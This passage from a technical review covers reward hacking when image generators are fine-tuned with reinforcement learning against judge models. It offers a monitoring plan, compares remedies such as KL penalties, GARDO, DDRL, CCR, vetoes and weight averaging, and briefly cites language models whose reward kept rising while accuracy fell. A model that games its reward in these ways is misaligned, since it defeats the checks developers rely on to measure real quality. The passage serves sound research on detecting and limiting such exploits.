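Late in training, the variance almost disappeared with the two smallest judges but stayed high with the largest. This doesn't prove that large judges resist reward hacking, although Wu and colleagues say it does. Even with the smallest judges, the generators scored above their untrained versions, and the human score doesn't measure variety or artifacts. The largest judge was also the most accurate, which alone could explain the better images.

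Reward variance can also be low without exploitation. This reward is a probability, so it can't exceed 1, and its maximum spread shrinks as the average approaches 1. The standard deviation can be as high as 0.5 when the average is 0.5, but only about 0.1 when the average is 0.99. Low variance may therefore mean that the images all passed an easy test, even if they don't look alike.

An exploit can at first increase the standard deviation of rewards within a group. Suppose a yes/no judge accepts "4:45" written on a clock face as the correct time, and every other image in a group of 24 fails. If one image has the writing, the standard deviation is 0.20. With 12 such images it reaches its maximum of 0.50, and with all 24 it is zero. The average reward rises throughout, so a developer who waits for a low standard deviation will notice the exploit only after nearly every image uses it. The developer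 also has to measure the standard deviation before GRPO divides by it.

The variety of the images is a more direct signal. An image model can convert each picture in a group into a list of numbers, and the average distance between these lists measures how different the pictures are. This would detect a group of 24 nearly identical pictures of doctors. It would miss garbled lettering if the nonsense differed in every image, and it could miss a drift towards anime if the anime pictures still varied.

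Counting attributes in images from many prompts can help detect exploitation. If the prompts don't mention people or a style, the shares of images that contain people or look photographic should stay close to the base model's. This works only for attributes that somebody thought to count. A loss of variety also isn't always bad, since a generator that stops making broken images becomes less varied.

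### Looking at the losses, and at the wins

A person still has to look at the images. In a loss audit, they examine the cases where a held-out judge picked the base model's image and sort them by what went wrong. Ban and colleagues used this method to find garbled text and unwanted photorealism that their win rates had not revealed.

Two models can have nearly the same win rate but different weaknesses. With Gemini as the judge, a FLUX.2-dev model trained with vetoes had a win rate of 0.635, and one trained without them had a win rate of 0.642. On the same 1,000 prompts, the first clearly lost on 234 and the second on 204, but only 92 prompts were clear losses for both.

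A loss audit can miss exploits because a judge decides which images count as losses. If an exploit also works on the held-out judge, the images that use it count as wins. Liu and colleagues' policy would have had very few losses to audit on the creative-writing benchmark. Auditors should therefore also check a random sample of images. If a fault affects 3% of all images, a sample of 100 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one example.

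Missing scores can also hide problems. In Nagori's experiments, a standard measure of faithfulness returned no score for 28% to 41% of answers from the policies that copied heavily, compared with 4% to 7% for the untrained model, so its average left out much of what those policies wrote. Arena's training of Ideogram-4 also left out some results. A VLM transcribed the lettering in each image, and if the transcription failed, the training program excluded that image from the spelling reward instead of giving it a low score. An increase in failures would therefore be easy to miss.

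### A monitoring plan

For a win rate near 0.5, the 95% margin of error from n independent comparisons is about 1.96 × √(0.25/n), which is 3.1 percentage points with 1,000 comparisons and 5.7 with 300. The margin for the difference between two checkpoints (saved versions of the generator) is up to 4.4 points with 1,000 comparisons each, and usually less when both use the same prompts.

In a 150-step run, one could repeat the following checks every 30 steps, except for the human comparisons. The sizes follow from these margins, but the warning levels are untested rules of thumb.

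| Check | Size | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate over the base model from two held-out judges, overall and for prompt-following alone | 1,000 prompts, each pair in both orders | A fall of more than 5 points from the best earlier checkpoint |
| Standard deviation of raw rewards within groups | Every training group | A fall by half while the average reward rises |
| Images without a score | Every training image | Twice the share at the start |
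| Variety and attribute counts | 50 open-ended prompts, 24 images each | A change of more than 10 points in any attribute, compared with the base model |
| Audit by a person | 100 random images and 50 clear losses | The same new fault in three or more images |
| Blind human comparisons with the base model | 300 pairs, once mid-run, once at the end and whenever the judges disagree | A win rate below 0.5 |

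The judging part of this takes fairly little compute. Using two judges, two orders and five checkpoints requires 20,000 comparisons, whereas Arena's training judge had to score 172,800 images, with a checklist for each.

A separate result for prompt-following is useful because an overall win rate can hide a loss in that area. This happened when Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev on Arena's preference score alone.

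Before training, the developer should have both judges score about 200 pairs of clean and flawed images, and should replace one judge if the two mostly fail on the same pairs. Both should score the same pairs again at every check, because a judge available only through a company's servers can change during a run. *A Triple-Robustness Analysis of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Multi-Hop Requirements Traceability* (2026) found that a language-model judge's verdicts matched 88% of the time when repeated on the same day, but only 56% of the time across different dates.

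The run should stop if the reward is still rising but both judges' win rates have fallen more than 5 points from their best. It should also stop if only one judge's win rate is down that much, at two checks in a row, and the audit finds a repeated fault. Requiring two signs reduces false alarms. If each check had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, five checks would produce at least one false alarm in 23% of healthy runs.

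If the judges' results fall on opposite sides of 0.5, as they did with Ideogram-4, the conclusion should rest on the human comparison. With 300 pairs, a result within 6 points of 0.5 would still be inconclusive and require more pairs.

Rising scores from both judges don't rule out exploitation. If the scores jump suddenly while the spread or the variety shrinks, the developer should pause the run and look at the images, because the held-out score in Liu and colleagues' experiments rose fastest once the policy had found an exploit. After the run ends, the developer should measure the final win rate on 1,000 new prompts, using a judge that wasn't used to choose the checkpoint.

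## What limits exploitation, and what does each remedy cost?

Stopping a training run early limits the damage from an exploit but gives up any real improvement that later steps would have brought. Other remedies are meant to keep that improvement by restraining the generator, correcting the judge or changing how several scores combine into one reward. Each has drawbacks, and none has ended exploitation so far.

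### Keeping the generator close to where it started

The KL penalty subtracts β × D from the quantity that training maximises. D measures how far the policy's distribution of images has moved from the base model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best trade-off between reward and penalty is a policy that produces each image x with this probability:

p(x) ∝ p₀(x) × e^(R(x)/β)

Here p₀(x) is the base model's probability. He and colleagues point out that when the base model produces two images equally often, the ideal policy produces the higher-scoring one e^(gap/β) times as often as the other, where the gap is the difference in their scores. In the example of the rubber-soled shoes and the wooden chair, HPS scored the flawed image 0.0069 above the clean one. With β = 0.01, the policy would produce the flawed image twice as often as the clean one, and with β = 0.04 only 1.2 times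 as often. A strong penalty makes small scoring errors nearly harmless, but it also suppresses real differences of the same size.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation (σ) undoes much of this protection, because it has the same effect as multiplying β by σ. In the earlier group with scores from 0.861 to 0.866, σ was 0.00187, so a β of 0.04 would act like one of 0.00007. The penalty is therefore weakest in groups with close scores, where the judge's errors are likely to matter most.

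Yuan and colleagues measured what the penalty preserves by training a small LlamaGen model with and without it. They compared large sets of generated and real images, using a neural network to turn each image into a list of features. FID (Fréchet inception distance) measures how much the average and spread of these features differ between the two sets, so lower is better. Recall is the share of real images that have a generated image close to them, and it falls when the generator stops producing some kinds of image. The Inception Score is higher when a classifier recognises each image confidently and the images cover many categories.

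| Version | FID | Recall | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5.46 | 0.46 | 193.6 |
| Trained with the KL penalty | 5.91 | 0.40 | 211.7 |
| Trained without it | 7.83 | 0.32 | 220.6 |

The penalty prevented about 80% of the damage to FID and more than half of the loss in recall, but it also reduced the gain in Inception Score by a third. The main runs used the penalty too and still eventually got worse, so it didn't prevent reward hacking. Yuan and colleagues evaluated the step-100 versions of the generators that work from categories and the step-300 version of the one that works from text prompts.

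Early stopping like this takes almost no extra effort if the developer already has a trustworthy measure of quality. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) argues that it doesn't address the causes of reward hacking. Early stopping also can't separate an exploit from a real improvement that the generator learns during the same steps.

The KL penalty can also limit how well a model learns new abilities. He et al. trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to draw between one and nine objects, then asked it for ten. The untrained model succeeded 1% of the time. GRPO raised this to 28% without a penalty and 27% with a penalty weight of β = 0.01, but only to 9% with β = 0.04.

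### Penalising only suspicious images

GARDO, the method that He and colleagues developed, applies the penalty only where it suspects the judge of a mistake. It changes training in four ways:

1. For each image, the program calculates the share of the other images in the batch that it beats according to the training judge. It subtracts the average share according to two auxiliary judges, ImageReward and an aesthetic predictor.
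2. It applies the KL penalty only to the images with the largest differences, initially the top 10%.
3. It replaces the reference model with the current policy after 100 updates, or earlier if the policy has drifted too far.
4. It multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from the most similar image in its group, as measured by the vision model DINOv3.

Suppose the training reward measures only whether a shop sign is legible. An image of a blurry street with perfect lettering might beat 95% of the batch on that reward, but only 30% and 20% on the auxiliary judges' scores, an average of 25%. The difference is 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70, so the image would probably get the penalty.

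The diversity rule does not change negative advantages, so a failed image gains nothing by being unusual. If two good images each have an advantage of +1 and distances of 0.30 and 0.10, their new advantages are +0.30 and +0.10. At distances below 1, the formula shrinks every positive advantage and shrinks those of near-duplicates most, although He and colleagues describe it as amplifying diverse images.

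The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after 2,000 steps of training on GenEval's checks. The version with an ordinary penalty used β = 0.01 and did not divide by the standard deviation.

| Version | GenEval (training reward) | HPSv3 | PickScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.84 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 21.92 | 15.60 |
| GRPO, ordinary penalty | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.50 | 21.73 |
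| GARDO without the diversity rule | 0.95 | 8.61 | 22.10 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 24.95 |

GARDO reached the full training reward and avoided most of the damage, but its HPSv3 and PickScore results were still slightly below the untrained model's. The ordinary penalty did better on both metrics but scored much lower on GenEval. The gain in diversity is partly to be expected, because DINOv3 is used both to reward diversity and to measure it. He and colleagues also report results from the two auxiliary judges as unseen metrics, although the method used those judges to help select which images to penalise.

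In a run that rewarded legible text, training from step 600 to step 1,400 raised the training reward from 0.92 to 0.96 but lowered HPSv3 from 9.75 to 9.51 and diversity from 21.60 to 21.03. Replacing the reference model may contribute to these declines, because the new reference contains any exploit the policy has already learned.

GARDO did better when He and colleagues combined it with DiffusionNFT. The combination reached 0.95 on GenEval in 400 steps, with an HPSv3 score of 12.17. An ordinary penalty took 1,200 steps to reach 0.90, with an HPSv3 score of 10.04. Even with the diversity rule, diversity fell by a third from the untrained model's level.

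### Choosing a better anchor

The usual penalty compares the generator with the base model on images the generator produces. *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* (2025) proposes DDRL, which instead keeps training the generator on a fixed set of real or synthetic images while optimizing it for the reward. NVIDIA argues that the usual penalties are unreliable and reports that people preferred DDRL's results in double-blind comparisons. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* puts the number of human evaluations at 10,000. DDRL needs a good dataset, and the generator will tend to inherit that dataset's style.

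Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Pretrained CFG Structure in RL for Diffusion Models*, compared several of these methods on Alibaba's Z-Image. Their own method, conditional contrast regularization (CCR), compares the outputs of a frozen copy of the base model with and without the prompt. The difference shows what the prompt adds, and CCR nudges the policy in that direction. The table gives scores from DeQA, an image-quality judge that was not part of any reward.

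| Training reward | Ordinary KL penalty | Larger KL penalty | DDRL | GARDO | CCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 3.24 | 3.17 | 3.64 | 3.36 | 4.33 |
| PickScore | 3.71 | 3.47 | 3.77 | 2.47 | 4.35 |
| HPSv2.1 | 4.05 | 3.38 | 3.41 | 2.91 | 4.46 |
| Several rewards combined | 3.87 | 3.51 | 3.74 | 2.71 | 4.36 |

A larger penalty lowered DeQA in every row, possibly because a penalty can only pull the policy back towards the base model. Untrained Z-Image scored just 3.02 without guidance, a standard technique that strengthens the prompt's influence during generation. CCR had the best score in every row and kept the training reward close to that of the ordinary penalty.

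GARDO also earned less training reward than the ordinary penalty in all four settings, which contradicts He and colleagues' results. But the new test comes from a team with a competing method, and GARDO's settings may not have suited Z-Image. Another important limitation is that DeQA is unreliable at detecting structural flaws. In Hong and colleagues' test, it preferred the clean image to the structurally flawed one only about half the time.

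### Training the judge on more votes

A judge that makes fewer errors leaves less to exploit. Ban and colleagues tested this by saving Arena's preference model at four points in its training, then training FLUX.2-dev with each saved version and the same checklists.

| Human comparisons used to train the judge | Generator's win rate over the base model |
|---|---|
| About 10,000 | 0.537 |
| About 100,000 | 0.607 |
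| About 500,000 | 0.611 |
| About 5.6 million | 0.642 |

The first 100,000 comparisons brought two thirds of the total gain. The gain from 100,000 to 500,000 is far too small to distinguish from sampling error, and the gain from the last increase is close to the margin of error. More comparisons don't remove the need for other safeguards, since training on the full preference model alone hardly improved FLUX.2-dev.

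Better prompts improve results with fewer resources. When Ban and colleagues trained on 10,000 filtered prompts, the win rate was 3.6 percentage points higher than when they trained on 100,000 unfiltered ones.

### Ignoring fragile gains

Small changes to an image can raise a judge's score without making the image look any better. Kim and Sim, in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, which appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, compare this to adversarial examples, where a tiny change to an image makes a classifier give the wrong answer. Their remedy replaces an image's score with the lowest score in its immediate neighbourhood:

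flattened score(x) = min r(x + δ), over all changes δ smaller than ρ

Suppose image A scores 0.34 but drops to 0.30 after the most damaging small change, while image B scores 0.33 and drops only to 0.32. The original judge ranks A higher, but the flattened judge, which uses the lower scores, ranks B higher. Kim and Sim approximate the minimum by taking a single step in the direction that lowers the score fastest, because finding it exactly would take too long. They do the same with the generator's weights, so that the score also has to stay high after a small change to the generator. The method doesn't require retraining the judge.

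During one run with HPSv2 as the judge, they tracked how much the score dropped under such a change. Larger drops correlated with lower scores from PickScore (−0.80) and ImageReward (−0.67). This fits their explanation, but any two quantities that drift steadily during a run will correlate.

The training results are more direct. The AlignProp training method lowered Stable Diffusion 1.5's PickScore from 20.55 to 20.21, but with flattening the PickScore rose to 21.53. The training judge's score also rose, from 24.93 to 32.02, so part of the benefit may come from more effective training rather than less exploitation. On the larger Stable Diffusion 3, PickScore barely changed. In a study with 17 people, 57% to 68% of choices favoured the flattened versions, though Kim and Sim consider the study too small to be conclusive.

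Flattening requires a judge whose score changes smoothly with the image. It also requires extra calculations at every step. It would work with a preference model or an expected score, but not with a checklist of written answers. Kim and Sim left GRPO-style training to future work. The method also can't remove broad biases. A judge that favors attractive faces or photographic lighting still favors them after any tiny change to the image, so the flattened score rewards them almost as much as the original did.

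### Retraining the judge during the run

A fixed judge cannot adapt to the exploits a generator finds. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) retrains the judge during the run, using reference images as examples that should score well. The paper reports win rates of 70.0% for image quality and 72.4% for aesthetics in human comparisons with Flow-GRPO and Stable Diffusion 3.

*CoRe* (2026) does something similar for video generators, updating the judge five to ten times for every update to the generator. With a fixed judge, generated videos scored increasingly higher than real ones, but retraining the judge kept the gap near zero.

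That result is partly what the method is built to produce, and it doesn't show that the videos looked as good as real ones. Retraining the judge also makes the reward curve hard to interpret, because scores of 0.8 at step 100 and step 500 come from different judges. A developer would need a fixed held-out judge to tell whether the generator had improved.

### Adding judges

Combining several judges helps only if they make different mistakes, as the HPS and object-detector run showed. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) found that using several rewards delayed reward hacking and made it milder, but exploits could still take over in a long enough run, so it also recommends early stopping.

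Language models show the same limit. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that groups of reward models reduced reward hacking but missed some exploits. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a panel of evaluators gave a smoother reward than a single evaluator, but late in training the reward kept rising while accuracy on math problems fell.

Extra rewards can also slow learning. When He and colleagues gave the reward for legible text 80% of the weight and two other judges 10% each, the generator learned to produce legible text much more slowly than with GARDO.

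### A veto instead of another reward

After their audit found garbled text and unwanted photorealism, Ban and colleagues built a detector for each. The text detector checks every image for meaningless or needlessly repeated lettering. The style detector compares each image with the base model's and works only on prompts that ask for a non-photographic style.

The detectors act on the preference score. The training program first standardises that score by subtracting the batch's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which gives z. The veto then changes z to:

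z′ = z − v × max(z, 0)

Here v is 1 if any applicable detector finds the fault it checks for, and 0 otherwise. A flagged image with z = +1.0 gets 0, and one with z = −0.5 keeps its −0.5. The checklist scores still count towards the reward.

An alternative is to add a reward for passing the detectors. A made-up group of four MaurzTV badges shows the difference. Half of the batch is flagged, so after standardising, the added detector reward is +1 for a clean image and −1 for a flagged one. The last three columns show how far each badge's total reward is above or below the group's average.

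| Badge | Preference | Checklists | No detector | Added reward | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished, with a garbled slogan (two of these) | +1.0 | −0.1 | +0.3 | −0.7 | −0.2 |
| Good and clean | +0.6 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +1.3 | +0.8 |
| Dull but clean | −0.3 | 0.0 | −0.9 | +0.1 | −0.4 |

Without a detector, training reinforces the garbled badges as strongly as the good one. The added reward fixes this but also reinforces the dull badge, whose only merit is that it has no garbled slogan. The veto discourages both the garbled badges and the dull one.

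This is why avoiding a known exploit should add no reward. Otherwise the generator could gain reward by leaving out all lettering, or by making every illustration flatter and cruder than the base model's. The veto doesn't remove this pressure completely, because clean images still gain relative to the group when other images lose their preference reward. But it never raises an image's total reward above what it would have been without the detector.

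The table compares the approaches on FLUX.2-dev. The last column comes from a model that averages the weights of the models in the first two columns.

| Preference model, evaluating judge | No detectors | Veto | Added reward | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena's, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.642 | 0.635 | 0.526 | 0.660 |
| PickScore, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.581 | 0.571 | 0.419 | 0.626 |
| Arena's, GPT-5.4 | 0.561 | 0.567 | 0.473 | 0.572 |
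| PickScore, GPT-5.4 | 0.611 | 0.585 | 0.411 | 0.623 |

The veto clearly beat the added reward, which made three of the four results worse than no training. But it didn't beat training without detectors. Those two models won for somewhat different reasons. Clean text accounted for 9% of the wins with the veto and 3% without detectors, and following the prompt accounted for 16% and 9%. Ban and colleagues don't report how often garbled text or unwanted photorealism still appeared, so the veto may have reduced both faults while making the images worse in other ways.

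Applying the style detector's vetoes without checking whether they suited the prompt lowered Gemini's win rate from 0.635 to 0.559 with Arena's preference model, but made almost no difference with PickScore.

### Can the detectors be fooled?

A detector works only on an exploit that somebody has already found. Blocking these two may lead the next run to a different exploit, which would require another audit and another run.

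The generator can also learn to exploit the detectors. It might replace nonsense lettering with real but irrelevant words, or add brushstrokes to an otherwise photographic scene. The same VLM, Qwen3.6-27B, answers the checklist questions and runs the detectors, so one blind spot could affect both.

The veto limits the damage from a fooled detector. An image that slips past keeps only its preference reward, so the generator does no better than it would without a detector. If the detector instead added a reward of its own, fooling it would earn the generator extra reward. False alarms can also penalize correct images. If a prompt asks for an invented alphabet, for example, the text detector could strip a correct image of its preference reward.

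### Averaging two generators

Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev with a LoRA adapter, a small set of learned changes to the model's weights, and kept the original weights fixed. Averaging these changes takes no further training, but the second run required 32 GPUs for up to 150 steps.

The averaged model has the highest win rate in every row of the table. With PickScore and Gemini, it leads the better of the two runs by 4.5 percentage points, more than sampling error would explain, but its other three leads are below 2 points and could be chance. A control supports the idea that the two runs complement each other. Averaging two checkpoints from the veto run gave win rates of 0.644 with Arena's preference model and 0.561 with PickScore, compared with 0.660 and 0.626 from averaging the two different runs. The average also beat both separate runs when Ban and colleagues used PickScore and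 only 1,000 training prompts, reaching 0.615 compared with 0.566 and 0.584.

Averaging two models can't correct a fault they share. On prompts where both had lost to the base model, the averaged model's win rate was only 0.304. Averaging may also bring back some of the garbled text and photorealism from the run without vetoes, but Ban and colleagues did not measure whether it does.

### The remedies compared

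The evidence in the table comes from image generators unless marked otherwise.

| Remedy | How it works | Evidence | Cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Penalises distance from the base model | Yuan and colleagues: recall 0.40 with it, 0.32 without | Slower learning, fewer new abilities | Hacking still occurs in long runs |
| Early stopping | Keeps a checkpoint from before the decline | Yuan and colleagues stopped at steps 100 and 300 | Later improvements | Exploits learned before the stop |
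| GARDO | Penalises images whose score other judges don't support | Full GenEval reward with less damage; poor results in a rival's test | Two more judges and a vision model | Errors that all the judges share |
| DDRL | Keeps training on a fixed set of images | Human votes in its favour; mixed results on Z-Image | A good dataset | Faults and tastes in the dataset |
| CCR | Preserves what the prompt adds in the base model | Best DeQA scores on Z-Image, in its developers' own test | Extra passes through a frozen model | Artifacts that DeQA misses |
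| More preference data | Reduces the judge's errors | Ban and colleagues: 0.537 to 0.642 | Millions of votes | Biases that the voters share |
| Flattened score | Ignores gains that a tiny change removes | Kim and Sim: other judges' scores rose too | Extra calculations and a smooth judge | Broad biases; untested with GRPO |
| Retrained judge | Updates the judge as the generator changes | About 70% human win rates | Reference images and a moving reward | Whether a rising reward means anything |
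| Several judges | One judge's errors may offset another's | Milder, later hacking | More computation, slower learning | Shared blind spots |
| Discretisation | Hides small gaps between scores | Language models: helps most where raw scores do harm | Small real improvements | Large errors and misplaced thresholds |
| Group win rates | Limit the influence of outliers | Less drift towards dark images | Extra comparisons if the judge works in pairs | Slight but consistent biases |
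| Targeted rubric questions | Penalise unwanted additions on strict prompts | Better than asking them on every prompt | Writing and labelling for each prompt | Whatever no question covers |
| Veto | Removes preference reward from known exploits | 0.635, against 0.526 for an added reward and 0.642 for no detectors | Audits, detectors and false alarms | New exploits and fooled detectors |
| Weight averaging | Combines two differently trained generators | 0.660, against 0.642 and 0.635 for its parents | A second training run | Faults that both parents share |
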